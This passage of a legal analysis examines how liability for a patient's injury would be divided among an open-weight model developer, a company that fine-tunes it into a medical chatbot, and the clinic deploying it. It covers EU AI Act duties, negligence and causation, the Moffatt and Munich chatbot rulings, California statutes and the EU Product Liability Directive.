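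Under the Act, a substantial modification of a high-risk system is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, the check that the system meets the high-risk requirements. The change must also either affect compliance with those requirements or alter the purpose for which the system was assessed. The definition does not depend on FLOP. CERRE suggests that the Commission's future guidance should consider changes to the model itself as well as new tools, revised system prompts, reconfigured filters and different arrangements for human oversight, several of which D could make on a settings page.

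For example, B may have had its system assessed on the assumption that a doctor reviews every answer about medication. If D switches off the review, it has probably made a substantial modification. But if B's assessment covered the system both with and without the review, D has only chosen one of the assessed settings. D's legal position therefore depends partly on a document that B wrote before D became a customer. CERRE observes that providers can choose strategically how broadly to define the scope of this assessment.

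CERRE also considers it unclear in some cases whether a company becomes the provider. For example, a retailer might use the vendor's settings to change how a recruitment system weighs candidates' scores, or periodically retrain the system on the latest twelve months of applications. Either could change who gets a job. A company that becomes the provider needs a new conformity assessment, although the Commission's Blue Guide does not require it to repeat tests on parts that the change did not affect.

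Changing a system's purpose is probably the most likely way for a clinic to become a provider by accident. Suppose B sells a general assistant for office work, which is not high-risk, and D writes a standing instruction for it to recommend treatments to patients. If the result is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, D is its provider. CERRE reaches the same conclusion about a company that uses a general-purpose system to build a tool for ranking CVs. In both cases, the company becomes a provider because of the new purpose, whether or not it has changed the system technically.

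A change of purpose is harder to identify when nobody decided to make it. In CERRE's hypothetical example, a company licenses an assistant for all its staff, and some in human resources start using it to summarise and compare CVs. At D, a nurse might paste a patient's symptoms into the office assistant. An assistant that can plan and use tools might also take part in high-risk work without anyone asking it to, and CERRE thinks Article 25 is poorly suited to that case.

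CERRE warns that a low threshold could turn many deployers into providers. Members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft gave the project support or input, though CERRE states that the views are the author's own. Companies that sell or use general-purpose assistants would benefit from a higher threshold. The warning seems right about occasional use by individual employees, but it is less persuasive if D's managers know that nurses consult the assistant about every patient and allow it.

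Whichever route D takes, B stops being the provider of that specific system. D must handle risk management, data governance, technical documentation, accuracy and the conformity assessment for a system whose training it did not see.

### When the duties apply

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed the high-risk duties, including those in Articles 25 and 26, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The position in December 2026 is as follows:

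| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Prohibited practices, such as social scoring | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's AI literacy | 2 February 2025; less strict since 27 July 2026 |
| Transparency duties in Article 50 | 2 August 2026 |
| Machine-readable marking by generative systems already on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Ban on using AI to make intimate images without consent or child sexual abuse material | 2 December 2026 |
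| High-risk duties for Annex III systems | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk duties for Annex I systems, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

Until August 2028, the AI Act requires fairly little of D when it deploys a medical chatbot. D must take measures to support its staff's understanding of AI, but no longer has to ensure that they reach a sufficient level. Data protection, medical and product safety law still apply. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) advises companies not to count on another extension, since the new dates do not depend on when the standards are published.

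Some systems will stay exempt for longer. If a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act's high-risk rules apply to its operators, including deployers, only once its design changes significantly. The exemption also covers later units of the same type and model. D could therefore keep using a chatbot that reached the market in July 2028 without having to meet the duties in Article 26. For systems intended for public authorities, the exemption ends on 2 August 2030. It may not last long for private clinics either, because vendors often replace the model behind a product, which could count as a significant design change.

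The rules for medical devices may also become lighter. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, so that it can limit some of the AI Act's requirements. This power covers Articles 9 to 15 and 17 to 25 but not Article 26, so the Commission could use it to reduce D's duties as an accidental provider but not to remove D's duties as a deployer.

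### Deployers in the United States, South Korea and China

Colorado's AI law of 2024 is the closest American parallel to Article 26. As enacted, it required deployers to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination when AI was a substantial factor in important decisions, including those about health care. Deployers had to run a risk management programme, assess the system's impact every year and notify the people affected. After an adverse decision, a person could correct wrong data and appeal, with human review where feasible. In 2025 the legislature postponed the law to 30 June 2026, which gave it another session to revise the text. The 2024 version is therefore a useful model of deployer duties, but it may not be what a Colorado clinic has to follow now.

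Texas law requires much less of private deployers. The state's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, mainly prohibits certain intentional uses, such as deploying AI to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully. It is stricter than EU law on one point that matters to E, because a health care provider that uses AI in connection with a service or treatment must tell the patient no later than the day the service or treatment is first provided, except in an emergency. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, and companies have 60 days to correct a violation.

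South Korea's AI Basic Act, also in force since January 2026, applies to companies that build AI and to those that use it to offer products or services. They must tell users in advance if a service relies on generative or "high-impact" AI, a category that includes uses in health care. Operators of high-impact AI also need risk management, human oversight and a plan for protecting users. The Act distinguishes businesses that offer a service from its users and the people it affects, so a clinic that only uses a purchased tool internally might count as a user and have few duties. The maximum fine is 30 million won, roughly $20,000, and the government announced a grace period of at least a year before imposing fines.

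Under China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, anyone who uses generative AI to offer a service to the public in mainland China is a provider, even if the service uses someone else's model through an API. The Measures largely lack the European distinction between provider and deployer. If D were a Chinese company with a public chatbot, it would be responsible for the content the chatbot produced. It would have to stop and remove illegal output, have the model corrected and report the matter to the authorities. Services capable of influencing public opinion also need a security assessment and a filing with the regulator. The Measures do not cover a tool that D's staff use only internally. They are administrative rules, and the criminal cases in China rest on other law.

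### Can a deployer comply without information from upstream?

As long as D remains an ordinary deployer, most of its duties under the AI Act consist of following B's instructions, which must describe the system's limitations, foreseeable risks and oversight measures. Deployers therefore have a fairly weak case when they object that the Act makes them responsible for risks that only B or A can see. The objection still has some merit, because D will have no instructions to watch for a fault that B never discovered.

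If D has become the provider, it needs much more from B, the initial provider, and the Omnibus strengthened D's right to get it. B must hand over technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. Authorities will be able to fine a company that refuses. Article 25 still protects trade secrets, so B and D may disagree about how much B must share.

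The duty to cooperate has a large exception. B owes D none of this help if B has clearly specified that its system is not to be changed into a high-risk one. Any company selling a general assistant has good reason to include this in its terms. D would then have all the duties of a provider and no right to B's documents. This seems fair if D deliberately used the assistant to treat patients, since the terms prohibited this and D could have bought a product made for the purpose. It is harder to defend if D became a provider because of how its nurses habitually used the assistant.

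The duty to hand over documents falls on whoever first supplied the system, so it covers B but not A, which supplied the model. *EU lawmakers set to agree on tighter value chain duties* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported in March that parliamentary officials wanted to extend cooperation duties to the providers of general-purpose models. The final text does this by requiring a company that supplies a model for use in a high-risk system to agree in writing with the system's provider on the information and technical access it will give.

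Suppliers of most open-source components do not need such an agreement, but the exemption expressly excludes general-purpose models. Read literally, the Act would require A to have a written agreement with the provider of every high-risk system built on its weights, including companies it has never heard of. This is hard to reconcile with the Act's rules for models, which excuse many open-source developers from preparing documentation for the companies that build on their work. The duty to make the agreement also falls on the provider of the high-risk system, and the Omnibus added it to the list of duties whose breach can lead to fines. If D had become that provider and A did not respond to its requests for an agreement, D could be in breach.

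Even A's documents would not describe B's fine-tune, and the fine-tune was too small to give B a model provider's duty to document it. If B sells a system assessed for advising patients, that system's documentation has to describe the fine-tune instead. D would do best to buy such a system, leave B's name on it and stay within the settings that B's assessment covered.

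## Negligence when several parties contributed to the harm

Patient E can sue before the AI Act's high-risk duties take effect, because her claim for compensation would rest mainly on negligence, which already applies to developer A, company B and clinic D. In common-law countries such as the United States, she would have to prove that the defendant owed her a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that the breach caused her harm, and that the harm is of a kind the law compensates. A duty of care is a legal obligation to take reasonable care not to injure someone, and a company breaches it by doing less than a reasonable company would have done. French law requires fault, damage and a causal link, with no separate element of duty, but the parties would argue about much the same facts.

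| Element | Developer A | Company B | Clinic D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duty | Arguable: A never dealt with E, but it released a model for others to adapt | Likely: B sold the model for advising patients | Clear: E was D's patient |
| Breach | Weak testing, or silence about a known flaw | Poor medical data, or no safety test after fine-tuning | No doctor's review, or careless standing instructions |
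| Causation | Usually the hardest element to prove | Depends on how B's version differs from A's | Depends partly on whether a doctor would have caught the error |
| Damage | E's injury | E's injury | E's injury |

### Duty and breach

It helps E that her injury is physical. Courts are slower to compensate purely financial loss and often require a special relationship between the parties. The starting rule for bodily harm is broader. In California, people are responsible for injuries they cause to others through lack of ordinary care, according to the California Legislature's analysis *AB 316* (2025). A would probably do better to argue that it took enough care, or that its conduct did not cause the injury, than that it owed E no duty of care.

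Reasonable care does not mean preventing every harm. American judges sometimes express it as a comparison, under which a company is careless if it skips a precaution for which

cost of the precaution < reduction in the probability of harm × size of the harm.

Suppose B could pay doctors €50,000 to check a sample of the model's answers before selling it, and the check would cut the probability of a €10 million injury by one percentage point. The check would reduce the expected harm by €100,000, so B would be careless to skip it. If it cut the probability by only a tenth of a percentage point, it would reduce the expected harm by €10,000, and B could reasonably skip it. Nobody is likely to know these probabilities for a newly modified model, and courts rarely make this calculation. They mostly ask what competent companies in the same position do and what the defendant knew.

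B knows, or should know, that fine-tuning can damage safeguards. It holds the weights, so it can repeat the safety tests after training, and it would struggle to justify selling a medical model without them. D, the clinic, cannot test the model as thoroughly, so a judge would probably expect simpler precautions, such as trying the chatbot on typical questions, reading complaints and having a doctor check answers about medication. A's position depends more on what it told people. If A's tests showed that ordinary medical fine-tuning weakened the model's refusals and A left this out of its documentation, E has a plausible case that A was careless.

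### Would the harm have happened anyway?

The usual test of causation is whether the harm would have happened "but for" the defendant's carelessness. With most machines an engineer looks for the broken part. A language model may answer the same question well on Monday and dangerously on Tuesday, so E's expert would have to ask the question many times and compare versions of the model. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

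| Version tested | Dangerous answers in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|
| A's original model, neutral instructions | 2 |
| A's original model, D's standing instructions | 6 |
| B's version, neutral instructions | 30 |
| B's version, D's standing instructions (what E used) | 90 |

The probability that a particular change caused a particular dangerous answer is then roughly

(rate with the change − rate without it) ÷ rate with the change.

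For B's fine-tuning, this gives (90 − 6) ÷ 90, or 93%. For D's instructions, it gives (90 − 30) ÷ 90, or 67%. A civil court generally requires only that causation be more likely than not, so both changes count as causes. The figures can add up to more than 100%, here 160%, because an injury can have several causes that were each necessary. The result exceeds 50% when a change more than doubles the rate, and American courts have accepted similar reasoning in cases about drugs and chemicals. The formula assumes that the fine-tuning never prevented a dangerous answer that A's model would have given.

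B would object to this comparison, with some justification, because fine-tuning a model is not careless in itself. E must compare B's version with the version a careful company would have produced from the same starting point. If that version would still have given 50 dangerous answers under D's instructions, the probability that B's carelessness caused the injury is (90 − 50) ÷ 90, or 44%. E would then lose against B, even though B's training made the model more dangerous.

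The claim against A is harder still. E has to identify what A did wrong and show that doing it properly would have prevented the injury. Showing that B could not have built its product without A's model is not enough. If her complaint is that A's safeguards were too fragile, she must show that better ones would have survived B's training. If it is that A failed to warn modifiers, she must show that B would have read the warning and acted on it. The case against A would be easiest if the original model gave the dangerous answer about as often as B's version does, but the table does not show that.

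Open weights make the comparison easier for E. Her expert can download A's original model and compare it with B's version, as long as copies of B's version and D's instructions survive. If A offered the model only through an API and has since withdrawn it, E needs A's cooperation to make the comparison.

### When a later act breaks the chain

A defendant can also avoid liability if the harm was unforeseeable, or if somebody else's later act was so independent that the court treats it as the real cause. Only the general kind of harm must be foreseeable. B did not have to predict E's illness or the wording of the answer, because anyone who sells a medical chatbot can foresee that wrong advice may injure a patient.

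A later party's carelessness rarely frees an earlier party from liability. Suppose D's standing instructions made the model less likely to send people to a doctor. B should have expected its customers to write instructions like that. B has a better argument if its manual required a doctor to review every answer and D switched the review off. Even then, E could question why B let customers switch it off from a settings page.

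The same reasoning applies between A and B. If B weakened a safeguard by accident, A would struggle to argue that this was unforeseeable, because published research has shown that ordinary fine-tuning can do it. A has a better defence if it took sensible precautions and warned modifiers. B's lack of intent does not help it much, because negligence does not require intent. If B did not test its model for damaged safeguards, it may be liable for failing to notice the damage.

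Deliberately removing a protection makes B's own position worse. B knew what it was removing, so the question is whether it had a good reason and replaced the protection with something else. A model that refuses to discuss lethal doses is of little use to a hospital pharmacist, so a supplier could reasonably remove that refusal in a product for pharmacists. Selling the same version to clinics for direct use by patients is much harder to defend. In the United States, conscious disregard of a serious risk can also lead to punitive damages, which are awarded on top of compensation.

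Deliberate removal of the safeguards usually helps A, because courts are more willing to treat a later party's wrongdoing as breaking the chain of causation when it is deliberate, particularly if it is a crime. But the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of American case law, contains an exception. If the likelihood of someone's misconduct is the hazard that made the defendant's conduct careless, the misconduct does not relieve the defendant of liability, even if it is criminal. E could therefore argue that the danger in publishing a capable model with easily removable safeguards is that somebody will remove them. This argument seems fairly strong for a model that can help with mass-casualty weapons, but weaker for a general model whose worst medical answers resemble those on a bad website.

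Williams and colleagues also classify legitimate improvements that someone can use to cause harm as unintentional. If B improves a model's knowledge of toxicology for emergency doctors and a user poisons a relative with it, the poisoner's decision will probably break the chain of causation. It might not if B had ignored reports of that kind of use.

### Whose statement is a chatbot's answer?

Clinic D might argue that the machine, not the clinic, gave E the advice. The best-known decision rejecting that argument is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claim heard by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the airline's chatbot about reduced bereavement fares. It replied that passengers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of the date of the ticket. The same answer linked to a page with the airline's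 policy, which did not cover completed travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

The tribunal treated the claim as negligent misrepresentation, a form of negligence involving false or misleading statements. Air Canada owed Moffatt a duty of care because it was selling a service to a consumer, and it had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot's answer, with no reason to know that one part of the website was more trustworthy than another. The damages were C$650.88, the difference between the C$1,630.36 Moffatt had paid and the C$979.48 the bereavement fares would have cost.

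Air Canada also argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to imply that the chatbot was a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". Later accounts, including Schneier's *AI and Liability* (2026), attribute the phrase "separate legal entity" to the airline, but it is the tribunal's paraphrase.

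The decision is a weak precedent. It comes from a small-claims body that decided on written evidence, with no lawyers on either side, and it does not bind other courts. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, and the events took place just before the release of ChatGPT, so the software may have been much simpler than a language model. The tribunal did not identify any test or check that the airline had skipped. In practice it came close to requiring a correct answer, which is more than negligence normally demands. A clinic with a documented testing programme might do better than an airline that offered no evidence of one.

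Schneier, a security researcher, would hold deployers responsible for AI agents as they are for human staff, since otherwise a company could escape liability by replacing its writers or doctors with software. This is persuasive as policy, but it would impose broader liability than negligence does. An employer is generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if it supervised the employee well. Software cannot be careless in the legal sense, so a court applying negligence must still find that D itself was careless.

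In the leading German case, LG München I (2026), a regional court in Munich ordered Google on 28 May to stop spreading false claims about two publishers in its AI Overviews, the summaries shown with search results. A query about one publisher and the word for "scam" had produced the answer "Yes" and a description of subscription traps and changing company names. Google argued that it was only a search engine, which under German case law is liable for other people's content only after notice of an obvious violation.

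The court held that the summaries were Google's own statements because they had their own wording and structure and contained claims that appeared in none of the linked pages. An article cited as the leading source did not mention the publishers. The court also noted that the publishers could not sue the owners of those pages, who had never made the claims. Google objected that users know they should check AI answers. The judges replied that whoever makes a statement is not excused because others can check it, and that a summary nobody could trust would be of little use.

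The court granted this interim injunction under a German rule that did not require the publishers to prove fault. A claim for damages would normally require intention or negligence, but some of the court's reasoning would still be useful there. The court found that Google could have compared each summary with its sources and had not done so, even after the publishers complained by email and through its online form. A company that ignores a specific complaint about its chatbot will find it difficult to show that it was careful.

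Google is both developer and deployer, so the judges did not have to decide which role made it responsible. They relied on the fact that Google had introduced the system and that only Google could influence the service and its algorithms. D controls the service, but A and B shaped the algorithms, so D could argue that the ruling covers only companies that control both. But the court's point about readers also applies to D, perhaps more strongly, because a patient who gets a complete answer from her clinic has even less reason to check it.

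*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) goes too far in concluding that any company placing a generative system between itself and the public now "owns what that system says". The Munich judgment is not final, and Google has announced an appeal (Security Management, 2026). Four days after the Munich ruling, a Berlin court rejected trade mark and unfair competition claims over AI summaries about imitation perfumes. The Berlin judges thought users understood the text as a summary of other websites, for which the search company provided only the technical framework, according to the law firm Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026).

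The two cases involved different legal claims, so both rulings could be right. Other German decisions are closer to the Munich ruling. Vetrugno lists a Hamburg ruling on a chatbot's fabrication and a Hamm ruling under unfair-competition law, which can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. In 2025 a Frankfurt court accepted that a search company could be liable for a false summary, but it dismissed the case because the summary at issue was not false, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). Even the Berlin approach would help D little, since a clinic's chatbot does not usually present its advice as a summary of other people's websites.

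### AB 316 and SB 813 in California

California's Assembly Bill 316, in force since 1 January 2026, added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code. Under this section, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. That wording covers A, B and D.

The section prevents a defendant from arguing that the model was an independent actor whose conduct broke the chain of causation. The law firm Baker Botts calls this prohibition "narrow but targeted". The section does not create a duty, reverse the burden of proof or make anyone automatically liable. Defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of other people or companies. B could argue that D's instructions produced the error, or that no competent developer could have foreseen it, but not that it escapes liability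 because the model invented the dosage by itself.

AB 316 bars the defence that the model acted by itself, but not the argument that nobody could have predicted what it would do. Both describe surprising behaviour, so defendants may be able to reintroduce part of the barred defence by arguing unforeseeability. Courts will probably ask how specifically B had to foresee the harm. If B only had to foresee that a medical model sometimes gives dangerous advice, the argument fails. If B had to foresee the particular mechanism, as might matter for an agent that takes an unexpected series of actions, AB 316 would have little effect.

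As first proposed, California's SB 813 would have given developers civil immunity for harm from a model certified by a private body, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025). The governor signed a very different text on 9 September 2026. It provides for the state to designate independent verification organisations, which are auditors with recognised expertise in AI risk, but does not require companies to hire one. The state has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements.

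The signed text of SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no longer includes the immunity. It says that nobody is liable solely for failing to comply with a standard under the law. In a suit over harm from AI, an audit's compliance with such a standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of," the action. SB 813 therefore affects civil suits only through evidence. A judge or jury may treat an audit as a sign of care and still find the company negligent. An audit of A's original model would prove little about B's version, because the fine-tuning came later.

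### Is carelessness the right test?

The case for relying on negligence law is that it already exists and adjusts to what people know. Once researchers discover a cheap way to test for damaged safeguards, skipping the test becomes careless without new legislation, and a company that took proper care is not liable for harm that happens anyway. *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages* (Ramakrishnan, Smith and Downey, RAND, 2024) argues that developers who neglect reasonable precautions already face substantial exposure under American law, although how courts would apply that law is uncertain. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) treats such liability as a complement to regulation. Williams and colleagues think that clarifying how tort law, the law of civil wrongs, applies to modifiers would keep regulation narrow,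 but warn that this may not be enough.

The main objection to negligence is that careful companies can still hurt people. If the best available methods leave 6 dangerous answers in every 1,000, some patients will be injured even though nobody was negligent, and they will bear the cost themselves. Hawthorne's *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue* raises the same problem for AI agents and questions whether negligence is adequate if reasonable care cannot eliminate the risk to third parties.

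In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Gabriel Weil adds that courts tend to ask whether the defendant skipped a particular precaution and seldom ask whether it should have released the system at all. He also points out that no company could pay for a catastrophe, so the threat of having to pay compensation deters too little. He favours strict liability for the most dangerous activities, and punitive damages in smaller cases that could have ended much worse.

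Negligence seems adequate for most of what B and D are likely to do wrong, because the precautions are obvious and a court can determine whether they took them. It is much less suited to A's decision to publish a very capable model, because a court hearing a lawsuit about one injury would have to weigh the release's benefits to millions of people against a small probability of an enormous loss.

### Dividing 10 million euros

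Suppose E proves her case against all three defendants. Her damages are €10 million, and the court assigns 20% of the fault to A, 50% to B and 30% to D, based on how badly each behaved and how much that behaviour contributed to the harm. These percentages do not follow from the probabilities of causation above. The defendants' shares are €2 million, €5 million and €3 million, but B is insolvent and pays nothing.

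Under joint and several liability, E can recover the whole €10 million from A or from D. Whichever pays can then claim a contribution from the other. If they split B's unpaid €5 million in proportion to their own fault (20 to 30), A takes on another €2 million and D another €3 million. If the court instead holds each party liable only for its own share, E collects €2 million from A and €3 million from D, and does not recover B's €5 million.

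Some American states mix the two rules. In California, joint and several liability applies to economic losses such as medical bills and lost earnings, while each defendant pays only its own share of non-economic losses such as pain. If €6 million of E's damages were economic and €4 million non-economic, she would lose only B's half of the €4 million.

| | Joint and several | Shares only | Californian mixture |
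|---|---|---|---|
| E receives | €10 million | €5 million | €8 million |
| A finally pays | €4 million | €2 million | €3.2 million |
| D finally pays | €6 million | €3 million | €4.8 million |
| E's uncompensated loss | None | €5 million | €2 million |

The choice of rule decides who bears the risk that B cannot pay. French courts generally let the victim recover everything from any one of those responsible, on the view that the victim should not suffer because another is insolvent. One objection is that A then pays twice its share because of the failings of a company it did not choose and may never have heard of. However, E did not choose B either, and she did nothing wrong. Because many modifiers are small firms with few assets, limiting each party's liability to its own share would often leave the injured person with a large part of the loss.

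The entries in the final column also assume that A and D both pay what they owe. If E collects everything from D, and D cannot enforce its claim against A in the United States, D bears the full €10 million.

### Indemnities, disclaimers and insurance

Companies can shift these losses among themselves through an indemnity, in which one party promises to reimburse another for certain claims. Suppose that B is solvent after all and that D agreed, in its subscription terms, to indemnify B for any claim arising from D's use of the model. E can still collect €5 million from B, because she was not a party to that contract and it cannot reduce her claim. B then recovers the €5 million from D, so D pays €8 million in total, although it was only 30% at fault.

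An indemnity also depends on the ability of the company that gave it to pay. If B had promised to reimburse D but went bankrupt, D would join B's other creditors and might recover only a small fraction of what it was owed. Clinics and shops that buy from start-ups commonly face this risk, because a claim large enough for them to need the indemnity may also bankrupt the supplier.

Licence disclaimers work in a similar way. Many open-weight developers use the Apache 2.0 or MIT licence, which supplies the model "as is" and excludes most liability to people who accept the licence. If A used one of them, B would struggle to recover its own losses from A. E never accepted A's licence, so the disclaimer does not prevent her from suing A for negligence. Under Apache 2.0, a company that offers its own customers a warranty also does so at its own risk and must indemnify the original contributors for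 resulting claims.

D has a relationship with E and may ask her to accept terms stating that the chatbot does not give medical advice. European consumer law generally treats terms that exclude a business's liability for personal injury as unfair. The statement may still matter as a warning, because a clear and prominent notice makes it less reasonable to follow an odd answer without asking a doctor. It would carry less weight if D had advertised the chatbot as a substitute for an appointment. In *Moffatt*, Air Canada tried to rely on contract terms, but the Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected the defence because the airline had not produced the terms.

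Insurance affects whether a defendant can pay. A liability policy may exclude claims involving AI, and insurers commonly refuse to cover harm that the insured intended, which could matter if B removed safeguards deliberately. If D's policy excludes the claim, D still owes E damages but may not have the money to pay them. Suppose B is insolvent, D's policy excludes the claim and D has only €2 million of its own. Under joint and several liability, E can collect the remaining €8 million of its €10 million in damages from A, even though A had only 20% of the fault and had never seen D's policy.

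## Strict product liability for a modified model

Patient E cannot win a negligence claim if company B took proper care. Under strict liability, B's care would not be a defence, though E would still have to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her injury. Manufacturers of cars and kettles have long been liable on this basis. It is less clear whether a language model is a product, and the EU, an American judge and a Chinese court have given different answers.

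The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which replaces the 1985 product liability directive, expressly defines software as a product. According to The Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026), this applies whether the customer installs the software or uses it through the cloud, and a company that is the provider of an AI system under the AI Act counts as its manufacturer. The definition excludes pure information, such as an e-book or source code on its own.

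Published weights are hard to classify. Like source code, they do nothing until someone runs them with other software, but they largely determine how the finished product behaves. A court would probably treat A's weights as software, or at least as a component of B's product.

B might argue that E's injury came from information. In 2021, under the old directive, the Court of Justice held that wrong advice in a health column, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for hours instead of minutes, did not make the newspaper a defective product. The comparison seems weak because the newspaper only carried a columnist's advice, while B's software generated the advice itself, which is what B sold it to do. No reported ruling has settled the point for AI.

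### What makes a model defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person has a right to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider all the circumstances, including how the manufacturer presents the product, the product's foreseeable use, the needs of its intended users and any ability it has to keep learning after release. B sells its model for advising patients, so E can expect more safety from it than from a general assistant.

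In the hypothetical tests, B's version gave 90 dangerous answers in 1,000 and a careful company's version gave 50. E's negligence claim against B failed on these figures, but she could win on them under the Directive. If patients are entitled to expect far fewer than 50 dangerous answers in 1,000, both versions are defective, and it does not matter that a careful company's version would also have been defective.

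However, a court might find that a medical chatbot that gives 2 dangerous answers in 1,000 is as safe as people can expect. E would then lose, even if she had received one of those two answers. Judges may also look at how safe comparable products are when deciding what people can expect, which would bring the test fairly close to negligence. But a better product on the market does not by itself make B's defective.

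B also has a defence if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. What B knew is irrelevant. The relevant time includes the whole period in which B controls the product, which lasts as long as B can supply updates. If researchers publish a test in 2028 that reveals the defect, B can no longer rely on this defence for a model it still runs. States can exclude the defence in some circumstances, and Finland will continue to do so, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026).

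### When a modifier counts as the manufacturer

Article 8(2) treats anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control, and then supplies it or puts it into service, as its manufacturer. If product safety rules already define a substantial modification, that definition applies, so the AI Act's different test may matter for high-risk systems. Otherwise the change must meet two conditions:

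- It alters the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
- It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

Neither condition refers to training compute. A fine-tune could meet both with a tiny fraction of the compute in the Commission's one-third rule, particularly if it removed safeguards. According to the legal research service DataGuidance, a software update or an AI system's continuous learning can also be a substantial modification.

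The words "outside the manufacturer's control" are harder to apply. A change is within A's control if A authorises or consents to it, and an open licence such as Apache 2.0 allows anyone to modify the model. If that general permission counted as consent, B would not be a modifier under Article 8(2), and A might be liable for a change it knew nothing about. Courts will probably require more specific consent, such as a partnership in which A approves B's version. Consent is easier to find when a customer fine-tunes a model through A's API, because A runs the training and can refuse the job.

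B is probably a manufacturer in any case. The ordinary definition covers anyone who develops a product or puts their own name on it, and B has done both with its patient adviser. D is not a manufacturer if it only uses B's product, so E's claim against D would still depend on negligence. If D presents the chatbot to patients as its own "Clinic D Assistant", it becomes a manufacturer too and is strictly liable, even though it did not train the model.

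### Was the defect in B's training or A's weights?

Suppose first that B's medical data taught the model a wrong dosage. B is liable whichever definition applies. A would be liable as the maker of a component only if the weights were defective, and A can avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when it published the weights. E's best reply is that a model whose safeguards disappear under ordinary fine-tuning was defective from the start. A may answer that the defect lies in B's design, because B chose to turn a general model into a medical one.

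If the wrong dosage was already in A's weights, a party that is a manufacturer only because of Article 8(2) can avoid liability by proving that the defect relates to a part of the product its modification did not affect. This defence works well for a car with new brakes and a faulty airbag, but it is hard to apply to a model because full fine-tuning makes small changes to weights throughout the file.

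B can argue the point in two ways. If it froze the original weights and trained a small add-on, it can at least identify a part that it left alone. Or it could compare the two models' behaviour. If A's original gave 88 dangerous answers in 1,000 and B's version gives 90, B's training made almost no difference to that rate. But the defence concerns a part of the product, and a court would have to read "part" generously to include a behaviour.

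B cannot use the defence if it is an ordinary manufacturer that built its own product around A's model. Such a manufacturer is also liable for defective components it integrated, including A's weights.

| | Defect from B's training | Defect already in A's weights |
|---|---|---|
| B as the maker of its own product | Liable | Liable for A's component too |
| B only as a modifier under Article 8(2) | Liable | Not liable if it proves the defect is in an unaffected part |
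| A as the maker of a component | Probably not liable | Liable, unless a defence or the open-source exclusion applies |

The first row seems the most likely reading for a company like B. It also suits E, who can sue B without finding out which company introduced the error. B can then seek reimbursement from A, though A's licence may disclaim liability to B.

The Directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, so it does not cover a student who publishes a fine-tuned model as a hobby. Supply can be commercial even if the customer pays nothing, so a company that gives away weights to attract buyers for its cloud service may well be covered. If A falls within the exclusion and B builds A's model into a commercial product, E can still claim from B but has no strict liability claim against A.

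### Evidence and damage

E must first present enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible. The court can then order B to disclose relevant evidence, such as test results and records of its training data, to the extent necessary and proportionate. B can ask for measures to protect trade secrets, but if it fails to disclose what the court orders, the court presumes that the product was defective.

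The court also presumes a defect if the product obviously malfunctioned, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of harm. The AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems could count as such requirements once they apply to medical devices in August 2028. If E establishes a defect and her injury is typical of it, the court presumes causation.

The most useful presumption for AI cases concerns complexity. The court must presume the defect or the causal link if E shows that it is likely and faces excessive difficulty in proving it. B can rebut any of these presumptions, but it then has to explain its own model, which it may be unable to do. Reed Smith reports that Finland and Sweden propose wording that could make the complexity presumption easier to use, and questions whether the Directive allows such wording.

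Germany's new law goes further on disclosure by letting courts also order third parties, including suppliers and software providers, to produce evidence (A&O Shearman, *New Product Liability Act Promulgated*, 2026). In Germany, E could seek A's test results while suing only B. If A refused without good reason, the court could penalize A but would not presume that B's product was defective.

Only natural persons have a right to compensation, though an insurer or heir can take over the claim. The Directive covers death and personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm. It also covers damage to property that is not used exclusively for professional purposes, and the loss of private data. E can recover her medical bills and lost earnings, and compensation for pain if national law allows it. B cannot exclude this liability by contract, and carelessness by D does not reduce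 what B owes E.

Much of the harm that AI can cause is outside this list. Jake Moffatt could not have used the Directive to recover his overpaid air fare, and the publishers that Google's summaries linked to scams could not have claimed under it either. A person whom an AI system rejects for a job because of her ethnicity has no claim under the Directive unless she also suffers one of the listed kinds of damage. If D has to withdraw the chatbot, it cannot recover its lost income.

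E has three years to sue from the date she knew, or should have known, about the damage, the defect and the liable company. The outer limit is 10 years, or 25 if a personal injury was slow to appear. For a substantially modified product, the outer limit restarts when the modifier supplies it.

### Which states have adopted the Directive

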